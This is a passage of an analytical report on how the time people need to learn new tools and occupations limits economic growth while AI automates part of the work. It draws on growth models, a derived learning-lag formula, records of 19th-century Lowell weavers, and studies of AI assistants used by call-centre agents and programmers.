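# How the speed of human learning limits growth while AI automates part of the economy's work

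## Why people must learn when AI does only part of the work

Economists who study automation usually break work down into tasks, which are units of work within a job, such as answering a customer's email, checking an invoice or fitting a pipe. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a machine that can do some of them usually can't do them all. Under partial automation, AI does some of the economy's tasks and people must still do others. The tasks left to people, called the remaining tasks, are those that AI can't yet do and those that it could do but nobody uses it for yet.

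When AI automates only part of the work, output depends on people learning to use the new tools and moving into the work that remains, and both take time. Workers don't have to adjust this way if nothing is automated, because they can carry on with what they know, or if everything is, because production no longer requires them to learn anything.

Most jobs will probably remain only partly automated for a long time. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 detailed tasks from a US database of occupations into 38 categories, then estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time among them. In only 2% of occupations did a single category take up more than half the time. So an AI system that does one kind of task perfectly will rarely take over a whole job. Older technologies rarely did either. Freund and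 Mann give the example of weavers, who kept working in large numbers after the power loom arrived but now fixed mechanical faults and kept several looms running at once.

A person may also stay on a task because automating it fully costs too much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of computer vision, describes work that a machine could technically do from end to end, but where developing the model costs too much and someone still has to interpret the results. Software then does part of the job and a person does the rest.

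### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI still does only part of the economy's work, even though the best models are now very strong. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and Mollick notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

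Tests on real work also show gaps in what AI can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects, from architecture to animation, well enough for a paying client to accept them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, which newer models have since overtaken in general ability.

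People use AI at work far less than its abilities would allow. Gallup found that, as of August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their role and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports that generative AI was used in 6.3% of all US work hours in May. Frequent users don't say that AI has transformed their jobs. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) gives a much higher figure: in about 49% of jobs, people have used the company's model Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This figure counts tasks that users have brought to Claude, so it doesn't mean that half of all jobs are a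 quarter automated.

### An office of ten people

A hypothetical office handles household insurance claims on contract for several insurers. Its ten employees each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total. Each claim takes two hours of work, so they handle 200 a week. They spend 48 minutes per claim on paperwork, which consists of reading the form, comparing it with the policy, entering the data and writing the letters. They spend the other 72 minutes phoning the claimant, looking at the damage and settling arguments about what the policy covers.

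Now suppose an AI system takes over the paperwork, which is 40% of the tasks measured by time, and costs almost nothing to run. The office then needs only 240 hours a week for its 200 claims, which frees 160 hours. The result depends on where those hours go.

If the insurers have more claims to send, everyone can stay and do more of the remaining work. If they spent all 400 hours on phone calls, visits and disputes, the office would settle 333 claims a week, two thirds more than before. In Freund and Mann's model, when a machine takes one task out of a job, the time spent on all the others rises in proportion. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses a similar mechanism in a model where the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. In that model, workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks people still do become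 more valuable.

In practice the office settles fewer than 333 claims a week, because someone has to check the system's output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steps that AI completes unchecked from steps where a person verifies the result. Suppose checking a claim takes 30 minutes at first, because staff don't yet know where the system tends to go wrong and so read everything. The office then settles 235 claims a week. Once staff can check a claim in 12 minutes, it settles 286. The software hasn't changed, so the additional 50 or so claims come from tool learning, or learning to use a new technology while staying in the same job.

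The manager might instead recombine the roles. Two people could check the system's output for the whole office while the other eight deal with claimants and damage. Whether that pays depends on how easily the paperwork can be separated from the rest of the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, puts this question at the centre of its account of AI and jobs. If handlers usually discover errors in the form during the phone call, separating the two tasks is expensive and the old job will probably stay intact. Demirer and colleagues add that broad jobs need people with more skills, and so higher pay, while narrow jobs need more handing over between colleagues. AI lowers both costs, and they do not predict whether jobs will get broader or narrower. Either way, people in recombined roles have to learn part of what a colleague used to do, which is more than learning a tool but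 much less than learning a new occupation. For example, someone who was quick with forms and avoided site visits may now have to judge a damp ceiling.

If the insurers still send only 200 claims, six people can do the work and four lose their jobs. These four are displaced workers, people who have lost a job because their employer automated, moved or ended the work. Other claims offices may have bought the same system, so the four may not find the same job elsewhere. If they can't, they need occupational retraining, which means learning a different occupation well enough to hold a job in it.

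In Freund and Mann's projections of how language models will affect work, office workers who are best at processing information leave their occupation and take large wage losses, while colleagues who are best at dealing with customers or coordinating stay and earn more. The model behind these projections holds the prices of each occupation's output fixed, and nobody has yet observed such results on that scale. They suggest that two people with the same job title can have to learn quite different amounts.

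The amounts also differ because a person who learns a tool on the job keeps producing in the meantime and already knows the subject, which seems to be most of what the tools require. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. Sessions met the strictest test of success 15% of the time when users seemed to be novices in the subject, and 28% to 33% of the time when they seemed to have intermediate skill or better. A model inferred both expertise and success from transcripts, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The claims handler who stays in the office has years of experience in recognizing a valid claim, while the one who retrains as an electrician starts as a novice, with or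 without AI, and produces little until the training is well along. Tool learning should therefore be the quickest of the three adjustments and occupational retraining the slowest.

### Freed hours and scarce tasks

If the four people who lost their jobs find nothing else to do, the economy settles as many claims as before and produces nothing more. The saving goes to someone, perhaps the insurers' shareholders or households with cheaper policies, and they will want to spend it. If what they want to buy requires human work, people who know how to do that work must spend hours on it. An hour that AI frees adds to output only when someone uses it for other work, whether in the same job, a recombined role or another occupation. This movement of workers, or of their hours, from automated tasks to remaining ones is called reallocation.

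FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series based on a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, estimates that generative AI saved 1.6% of all US work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later. The later figure is about 52 minutes per 40-hour week, averaged across all workers. If all of that time were wasted, putting it to use would raise output by roughly 2%, so the US can't be losing much more output than that at present by failing to reallocate saved time. This estimate excludes the hours that people could save but don't because they haven't learned the tools.

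Where the saved time goes is much less clear. In a poll described in EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 26% of AI users said they spent it on additional tasks, but this is weak evidence because the poll's sponsor sells time-tracking software. There is better evidence on who saves the time. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week. This group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. Somebody who gains a whole working day can take on different work, but ten minutes saved here and there probably don't lead to any.

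It also matters which tasks the freed hours go to. Even if the claims system could do the paperwork for a million claims a second, the office would still settle at most 333 a week, because each one needs 72 minutes of a person's time. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls tasks that limit output in this way "weak links". When every task is essential, the scarcest one limits total output, however abundant the others become.

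A whole economy can work around a shortage more easily than one office can. If home visits are scarce, for example, insurers can settle some claims from photographs. How far such substitution can go is an empirical question, and growth models usually express the answer as a single number. Jones and Tonetti think it doesn't go very far. In their model, slowly improving human labour limits output even after machines have taken over most tasks.

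Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) argue in *The Remainder Effect* that as automation spreads, skill at the remaining tasks becomes more valuable at all skill levels. If they are right, delays in learning those tasks also lead to more lost output. For example, a month in which a trainee electrician can't yet wire a house holds back more output when everyone is waiting for electricians.

Firms also need time to redesign workflows and jobs around a new technology before they benefit from it, so measured productivity can stall or fall before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. This delay is separate from the time a worker needs to become productive with a new tool or in a new occupation, and it would exist even if every employee could learn overnight.

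### Takeoff, and two questions

Partial automation may not last. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of economically valuable tasks to doing nearly all of them. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines it more precisely as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. Davidson acknowledges that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the turning of the wrench. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. Nick Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* uses "takeoff" for the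 period between human-level AI and AI far beyond it.

Davidson's definition is about what AI could do. The model behind it leaves out the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, and much of the learning in the claims office would happen during that lag.

How much slow learning reduces growth during partial automation depends on how long that period lasts. Suppose a displaced worker needs two years to become useful in a new occupation. If AI goes from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them in three years, the losses could be large but brief, and some people would qualify for work that AI had taken over while they were studying. If that takes twenty years, far more people would finish their training in time to use it. The loss in any one year could then be quite small, but the losses would continue for many more years.

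## How growth models treat workers whose tasks are automated

Economic models of AI and growth calculate how much an economy can produce as AI takes over more tasks, so they need a rule for what happens to the people who used to do those tasks. In the leading models of takeoff, these workers normally move to the remaining tasks at once and do them as well as anybody else. The models leave out the time workers need to learn the new tasks, and in this respect they overstate growth during partial automation.

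### Workers who move at once, or never

Davidson's model of takeoff speeds assumes that when AI automates 20% of tasks, everyone who did them immediately starts on the other 80%, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. Davidson has acknowledged that this is unrealistic and that takeoff would be slower if the model included delays in workers changing tasks, though probably not by much, because AI research would be little affected. The assumption fits a coding assistant, which speeds up one part of a programmer's job and leaves the programmer to do the rest, but not an AI system that takes over a whole occupation, such as truck driving.

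Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment buys computing power, developers use it to train and run more capable AI, the AI automates more tasks, and the economy grows, leaving more to invest. An imaginary planner makes all the decisions, including which workers do which tasks, and aims to give households as much as possible to consume over time.

By default, the planner can move any worker to any remaining task at no cost. Users can also switch to the opposite extreme, in which each worker only ever has the skills for one task and has no work if AI automates it. The paper's limitations section lists what is missing between these extremes, including retraining periods, job search and the difficulty of moving to where the work is.

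Epoch chose the extremes because they are easy to compute. In both cases, the model has to track only the total number of workers. If workers took time to move between tasks, the planner would have to consider when AI is likely to automate each task before sending anyone to learn it, so every decision about workers would depend on decisions about AI investment. People choosing what to retrain for face the same problem with much less information.

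In one passage, *GATE* says that the choice between the extremes typically has a modest effect on the path of output growth, but in another it says that the simplification has "material implications for the model's predictions".

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, ran the model with workers who can't move, but they also added two other assumptions that slow growth. One makes research spending less productive, to reflect that AI firms can't capture all the value of what they discover. The other makes investors unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30% of tasks. With all three assumptions, world output still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

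In the default version, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. The three frictions together therefore seem to remove about half of the growth at that stage. Potlogea and Ho write that such frictions "did less than we expected". But they don't report a run in which workers' immobility is the only friction, so we can't tell from their results how much of the slowdown comes from labour.

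The exact growth rates don't deserve much trust either. The default version predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the predictions depend on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It also calls both labour settings unrealistic and presents them as a simple way to test how much reallocation matters.

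### How much reallocation adds

The size of the effect follows fairly directly from the formula that *GATE* uses to combine tasks. The model adds up the work done on all tasks into one quantity, T, which is the economy's total labour input from people and AI together:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Tᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, and the integral sums over all tasks, which the model numbers from 0 to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, so extra work on one adds no output without extra work on the rest. If σ is 1 or more, a huge supply of some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. Epoch's model allows only values between 0 and 1, for which ρ is negative and scarce tasks limit output.

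The calculation that follows is an original derivation from this formula and doesn't come from the GATE paper. Suppose that L workers divide their time evenly among all tasks, so that T = L. AI then automates a share f of the tasks, and AI labour becomes so abundant that the economy has as much of these tasks as it could want. Because ρ is negative, a very large Tᵢ raised to the power ρ is close to zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum. What is left depends only on the remaining tasks:

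T = (1 − f)^(1/ρ) × (workers per remaining task)

If nobody moves, each remaining task has the same number of workers as before, and T = (1 − f)^(1/ρ) · L. If everyone moves at once, all L workers share the remaining tasks, so each task has L/(1 − f) workers and T = (1 − f)^(1/ρ) · L/(1 − f). Free movement therefore multiplies T by 1/(1 − f), whatever the value of σ.

For example, suppose AI automates half of all tasks and σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. T rises to 2L if nobody moves and to 4L if everyone does. The table gives T for other shares with the same σ.

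| Share of tasks automated (f) | T if nobody moves | T if everyone moves at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1L | 1.2L |
| 30% | 1.4L | 2.0L |
| 50% | 2L | 4L |
| 80% | 5L | 25L |

The insurance office with ten employees is the special case in which σ is 0. AI took over 40% of the work there, and moving the freed hours to the remaining work raised the maximum from 200 claims a week to 333, a factor of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. With a higher σ, the economy gains from automation even if no workers move to other tasks, because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper.

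An example in Epoch AI's documentation agrees with the formula. If ρ is −0.5 and a third of the tasks receive unlimited labour, the total rises by a factor of 2.25. This assumes that workers stay on their original tasks. If those on the automated tasks moved to the other two thirds, the total would rise by a further factor of 1.5, to about 3.4 times its starting value.

The formula also gives the share of growth that depends on people moving. In the example with half of all tasks automated, T doubles twice, from L to 4L, and only one of those doublings requires people to move. More generally, the logarithm of T rises by −ln(1 − f)/(1 − σ) if people move freely and by σ times that amount if no one moves. Reallocation therefore accounts for a fraction 1 − σ of the growth in T, however many tasks AI has automated.

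The default in *GATE* is ρ = −0.65, which means that σ is about 0.61 and reallocation supplies 39% of the growth in T. The model accepts values of ρ from −5 to −0.2, and reallocation's share falls from 83% to 17% across this range. Epoch based the default on estimates of long-run substitution in the whole economy, and acknowledges that there is very little evidence on how well tasks replace one another. During a fast takeoff, firms and households would have only a few years to find ways around a shortage, so σ would probably be lower than its long-run value and reallocation would supply a larger share of the growth.

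Output changes proportionally less than T, at least at first, because production also needs buildings and equipment. In Epoch's model, output depends on T raised to the power 0.65, and capital accounts for the rest. If half of all tasks were automated, an economy where everyone moves would produce about 57% more than one with the same capital where nobody does. As investment caught up with the extra labour, the gap would widen towards a factor of two.

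The factor 1/(1 − f) is also an upper limit, because the supply of AI labour is never unlimited. If AI supplies ten times as much work on each automated task as people used to, with half of all tasks automated and σ at 0.5, the gain from free movement is a factor of about 1.8 instead of 2. The limited supply matters most when AI has automated nearly everything. The formula then implies enormous gains from moving the whole workforce into the few remaining tasks, but AI labour would run short long before the economy reached those gains.

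Letting workers move freely between tasks has a modest effect early on, adding at most 11% to T when AI has automated a tenth of all tasks. But it can double T once AI has automated half of them, which is hard to call modest. The claim that the effect is modest makes more sense if it is about whether growth accelerates at all. At Epoch's default σ, about three fifths of the growth in T would happen even if no worker ever changed tasks, which may be why Potlogea and Ho still found very fast growth with immobile workers.

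### A model with job search

Real economies lie between these extremes, as does the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The model divides US workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62% of workers, and AI takes over some of their tasks. AI doesn't directly affect the other occupations, such as construction. As AI spreads, cognitive occupations need fewer people and the others need more.

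Someone who loses a cognitive job in this model can look for work in both groups, but in normal times searching in the other group is only 17% as effective as searching in their own. Korinek and colleagues chose this number to match US data, in which about one in seven unemployed people who find a job switch groups. In their most extreme scenario, they lower it to 4%. They reason that managers and professionals switch less often than office and sales workers do, and that switching gets harder when many people try it at once.

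The results show that an economy can grow quickly while many of its workers are idle. In the extreme scenario, AI performs about 30% of the economy's work by 2030, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 21.5%, and unemployment rises from its normal 3.8% to 11.9%. Yet output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15.4% a year. In a milder scenario, AI performs 12% of the work, unemployment reaches 4.6% and output is 8.3% higher. Korinek and colleagues don't attach probabilities to these scenarios.

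This model represents learning only as difficulty in getting hired. Anyone who gets hired earns the new group's wage from the first day, so in the model a former software engineer wires houses as well as an electrician with twenty years of experience. Moving between tasks within a group requires no learning, so when new cognitive tasks appear, fully competent people are available to do them immediately.

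The unemployment figures don't measure learning time. They leave out people who have found a job but aren't yet good at it, and they include people who are out of work because wages in cognitive occupations fall too slowly for employers to keep everyone on. A model of learning needs to include the share of workers who have left their old tasks and aren't yet productive in new ones.

### When learning takes time

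None of the models described above includes this quantity, but a small addition to Epoch's formula can supply it. The derivation is again original to this report and uses two numbers. The automation rate, h, is the share of the remaining tasks automated each year. The learning lag, τ, is the average time between a worker losing a task or job and becoming productive in other work.

Let u be the share of workers who are still learning. The others, a share of 1 − u, are spread evenly over the remaining tasks, so AI displaces h(1 − u) of the workforce each year. Learners finish at a rate of 1/τ, which means that half of them finish each year if the lag is two years. The yearly change in u is the number who start learning minus the number who finish:

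u′ = h(1 − u) − u/τ

If h and τ stay the same for long enough, these two flows become equal and u settles at

u = hτ/(1 + hτ)

Only people who have finished learning contribute to the remaining tasks, so T is 1 − u times what it would be under free movement, and this factor settles at 1/(1 + hτ). Suppose AI automates 10% of the remaining tasks each year, a pace that would automate half of all tasks in about seven years. With a lag of two years, u settles at 0.2/1.2, or 17%, so one worker in six is learning at any given time and T is 17% lower than if people could move at once. The table shows where u settles for other illustrative values, which are not forecasts.

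| Learning lag (τ) | h = 2% a year | h = 10% a year | h = 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| 1 year | 2% | 9% | 23% |
| 2 years | 4% | 17% | 38% |
| 4 years | 7% | 29% | 55% |

The damage depends only on the product of h, the rate of automation, and τ, the time learning takes. Doubling the rate of automation does as much damage as doubling the learning time, so a lag that hardly matters at today's pace could do much more damage in a fast takeoff. The lag averages quick tool learning and slow occupational retraining.

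A steady learning lag lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. Once u has settled, the same share of workers is missing every year, so T stays a fixed percentage below its path under free movement and grows at the same rate. That rate is h/(1 − σ) plus any growth in the workforce. With h at 10%, σ at 0.5 and a constant workforce, T grows by 20% a year whether people need two years to learn new work or no time at all.

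The learning lag slows growth while automation is speeding up, because more people start learning each year than finish, which raises u, the share of workers who are learning. Suppose h has been 2% for a long time and jumps to 10%, with a lag of two years and σ at 0.5. If workers could move at once, growth in T would jump from 4% to 20% a year. With the lag, it jumps to only 12% at first, reaches about 15% after one year and 18.5% after three, and then slowly approaches 20%. By the end of this adjustment, u has risen from 4% to 17%, and T is about 13% lower than if u had stayed at 4%.

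When automation slows down, fewer people lose their tasks while those who lost them earlier are still finishing their training, so for a while T grows faster than it would under free movement. This fits Erdil and Besiroglu's argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that a lot of automation in a short time could cause a large but possibly temporary surge in output. Slow learning would weaken the start of such a surge and move some of the growth to the end. But if AI automated everything before people had finished learning, they would never produce that later growth.

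We can also express the loss as a delay. In the example with h at 10% and a two-year lag, T reaches any given level about eleven months later than it would under free movement. As long as automation continues at a steady rate, this delay is shorter than (1 − σ)τ, which is one year here. It is shorter than the learning lag because part of the growth in T doesn't depend on anyone moving. If σ were close to 0, and all the growth had to come from people taking up new work, the delay could be almost as long as the lag.

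Erdil and Besiroglu found that, in a simple growth model, the growth rate falls only slightly if investment in AI workers takes several years to have its full effect. A delay in building up the AI workforce differs from a delay in teaching people, but in both cases a process that keeps going can largely make up for a fixed delay.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that learners produce nothing, which is too pessimistic. Trainee electricians carry cable and fit sockets well before they can wire a house. If learners on average did half the work of a fully trained person, the 17% loss in the example would shrink to about 8%. The loss would usually be even smaller for tool learning.

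It also assumes, too optimistically, that everyone who has finished learning is equally good at everything. A brilliant claims handler may become a mediocre electrician, and more time would not change that. People would presumably choose work that suits them where they can, but they will have fewer options as AI takes over more tasks. Even if workers could move freely, output would therefore rise by less than the factor 1/(1 − f) suggests.

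New tasks could change the result in either direction. Epoch's model has a fixed list of tasks, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume in their mildest scenario that one new task appears for every two that AI automates. Their new tasks are in cognitive occupations, so some displaced workers could move to work similar to what they already know. But workers still have to learn the new tasks, and there may be no experienced people to teach them.

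Capital is another omission. A newly trained electrician needs a van and tools, and the employer may need time to buy them. If capital arrives slowly, the economy can't make full use of the extra workers, so slow learning reduces output by less than the fall in T suggests. With capital fixed and T raised to the power 0.65, as in Epoch's model, a 17% fall in T lowers output by about 11%.

The automation rate is fixed in the formula, but in *GATE* it depends on how much the economy can invest in AI. If slow learning lowers output, the economy has less to invest, and automation may slow down. A steady lag could then lower the growth rate as well as the level of output. This effect would be small if AI developers could borrow from investors who expect large returns later, and larger if they had to pay for new computing power out of current revenue.

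If AI automates an occupation while people are still training for it, they may have to start another course. Their lag, τ, is then longer than one course, and the difference grows as automation speeds up. The lag could also rise because too many people want to train at once. A value of τ from a period of slower automation may therefore be too low for a scenario with very fast automation.

For long-run growth, the most important omission is probably people who never move. Some displaced workers retire early or give up looking for work, and unlike learners, they don't come back. Suppose AI automates 10% of the remaining tasks each year and one in ten displaced workers leaves for good. The workforce then shrinks by a little under 1% a year, and growth in T is lower by the same amount while automation continues at that rate. If all displaced workers left, which is the case in which nobody moves,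 growth in T would be lower by 10 percentage points a year.

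## How long it takes to learn a new tool in the same job

A claims handler who needs six months to get used to a new system still settles claims during that time, so the handler loses less than six months of work. To use the formula hτ/(1 + hτ) for tool learning, we first have to convert learning time into the full-speed work lost.

### Learning curves and lost output

A learning curve plots a worker's hourly output against time spent on the job or with the tool. It usually rises steeply at first and then flattens. The total output lost to learning equals the time to full proficiency multiplied by the average amount by which hourly output falls below its final level during that time.

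In the insurance office, staff settled 235 claims a week when they first got the AI system and 286 once they could check its output quickly, so they started 18% below full proficiency. If the gap closed steadily over six months, the shortfall averaged 9%, which adds up to a little over two weeks of full output. This is a loss only compared with what practised staff could do with the same system, because the office never fell below the 200 claims a week it managed without AI.

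People tend to learn fastest at the beginning, which makes the loss smaller. A simple way to model this is to let the gap shrink by the same proportion every month:

y(t) = y* × (1 − s·e^(−t/k))

Here y* is output at full proficiency, s is the shortfall on the first day as a fraction of y*, t is the time since then, and k sets how slowly the gap closes. The total loss over all future months is s × k, measured in months of full output if t and k are in months. After a time of 3k, 95% of the gap has closed, and the shortfall has averaged about a third of its initial size. If the office closed 95% of its gap in six months in this way, it would lose about a week and a half of full output.

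Real learning curves can mislead because workers come and go. Suppose half of a call centre's recruits resolve two problems an hour, the other half resolve three, and nobody improves. If the slower half quit within a year, the average rises from 2.5 to 3, and a chart of output by length of service appears to show learning. The best evidence therefore follows the same people over time. It also measures their output without relying on their own opinion or the toolmaker's.

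### Weavers who took on a third loom

Some of the best records of people learning to work with a machine come from the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts. A power loom wove by itself, but it stopped when its thread ran out or something went wrong, and stayed idle until the weaver dealt with the problem. The payroll books of one mill, the Lawrence Company, record the monthly output of each weaver in a room of 144 looms from 1833 to 1855. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) used these books to separate the effect of the weavers' learning from the effect of better machines.

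Bessen writes that a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, partly because beginners caused faults and noticed them late. Beginners improved quickly at first and then more slowly, over six months or longer.

In 1842, during a depression, the Lowell mills gave each weaver three looms instead of two. Even experienced weavers couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. Output per loom took 12 to 18 months to recover, and Bessen puts the total loss at about 15% of a loom's annual output. Bessen also estimated how much cloth the mill lost while training each new weaver. The last column of the table converts these losses into weeks, using Bessen's figures for a normal year (300 days of 12.5 hours, at 3.83 yards per loom-hour).

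| Who was learning | Output lost while learning | Equivalent at full output |
|---|---|---|
| New weaver, two looms | 2,783 yards | 5 weeks |
| New weaver, three looms | 10,502 yards | 13 weeks |
| Experienced weavers moving from two looms to three | 15% of a year's output per loom | 8 weeks |

So over a learning period of a year or more, the mill lost about two months of full output from each loom. Even then, each weaver probably produced more cloth than before, since three looms at 85% of their old output produce about as much as two and a half did before.

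Training a new weaver took more than twice as many weeks on three looms as on two, although the looms were the same. Bessen suggests that the additional skill was anticipating stoppages and coordinating work across looms. Bessen's related paper, *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, found that weavers' skills became more valuable as machines took over more of the tasks. Tools that do more of the work may therefore take longer to learn if they leave the person with more to supervise. Someone who runs five AI agents at once may be in a similar position to a weaver with a third loom.

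Other explanations for the dip and recovery fit the records less well. The mill kept the same looms until 1867, so new machines can't explain the recovery. If the weavers had recovered by working harder, they should have produced the most in the summer of 1842, when the mill paid the most per piece, but output didn't clearly rise until early 1844. Slow learners may have left, which would make the curve for new weavers look steeper than any individual's progress. This is less of a problem for the 1842 dip, because most of the weavers were already experienced and still fell behind.

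The weavers' skills were worth much more than the cost of learning them. Output per weaver grew by 2.9% a year between 1835 and 1855. Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of that to inventions and other technical changes, and most of the rest came from skill.

The mills could have moved to three looms per weaver earlier, but it would have been unprofitable. By 1842 cloth had become cheaper relative to wages, so the output lost while weavers learned cost less, and weavers were staying longer. An earlier paper, *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen, 2003), found that literate weavers learned faster but local residents stayed longer, and that the mills increasingly hired local people, including some who couldn't read. Employers have less reason to pay for a year of slow work while staff learn a tool if they expect the staff to leave or the tool to be replaced soon.

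### Call-centre agents with an AI assistant

The call-centre study *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the closest substitute we have for twenty years of payroll records on AI tools. It used data on 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

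With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience and AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. This is a large change in the learning curve for customer support, but it doesn't directly measure how long agents took to learn to use the assistant.

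A chart described in NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* follows agents who got the assistant in their fifth month. By the tenth month they resolved about 3.2 problems an hour, while agents who never had it resolved about 2.6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents followed the suggestions more closely over time, and that those who followed them most closely gained the most. So there was probably some learning, but agents didn't need to master the tool before it helped them. They only had to judge whether a suggested reply was good, and they were already used to writing replies.

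Agents who follow the suggestions more closely aren't always using them better. The most skilled agents also followed them more closely, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations.

The assistant made new agents less likely to quit, which could distort these results. The true gain is larger than measured if the agents who stayed because of it were weaker than average, and smaller if they were stronger. The best evidence that individuals learned something comes from software outages. When the assistant stopped working, agents still did better than they had before they first got it. Ordinary experience might explain part of that improvement, but it was largest among agents who had used the assistant more and followed its suggestions more closely.

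*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a newer experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, in which randomly chosen customer-service agents were given an AI assistant. These agents identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received better ratings, but they were no better at solving the problems. The estimated gain, and any learning curve drawn from such data, therefore depends on whether one measures customer satisfaction or problems solved.

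### Experienced programmers

AI coding tools take more skill to use than suggested replies do. A programmer has to decide which work to give the tool, describe it well enough and find the mistakes in the result. In early 2025, this extra work made some very good programmers slower.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

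The trial did not clearly show that lack of practice caused the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, before, but everyone got some basic training, and those with earlier experience slowed down about as much as the others. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. With only 16 developers, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and they warn against relying on comparisons between small groups.

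It seems more likely that the tools weren't good enough for this work. The developers rejected more than half of what the AI produced, and slowed down more on tasks they knew well. Practice can't do much about unreliable output except teach people when not to use the tool. These developers would have had trouble learning even that, because they believed the AI was saving them time.

In August 2025, the organisation that ran the trial began a larger one with newer tools, 47 new developers and ten from the first group. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. These results do not establish that practice helped. Both estimates are compatible with no effect (the confidence interval for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more), the tools had also improved, and the new developers worked on a more varied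 set of projects.

METR considers the data unreliable because the people and tasks most helped by AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Some worked on something else while their AI agents ran, and then couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

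The effect also seems to vary a lot between people and tasks. TFD (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on the tasks where developers had expected to gain most, and 25% for the developer with the highest estimate. The highest of several dozen noisy estimates will usually be too high, so this doesn't establish that a skilled user gets four times the overall speed-up.

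Coding agents have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, concludes from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, assuming that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the gain reflects both better models and people getting better at using them, and we can't tell how much came from each.

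### Longtime users of Claude

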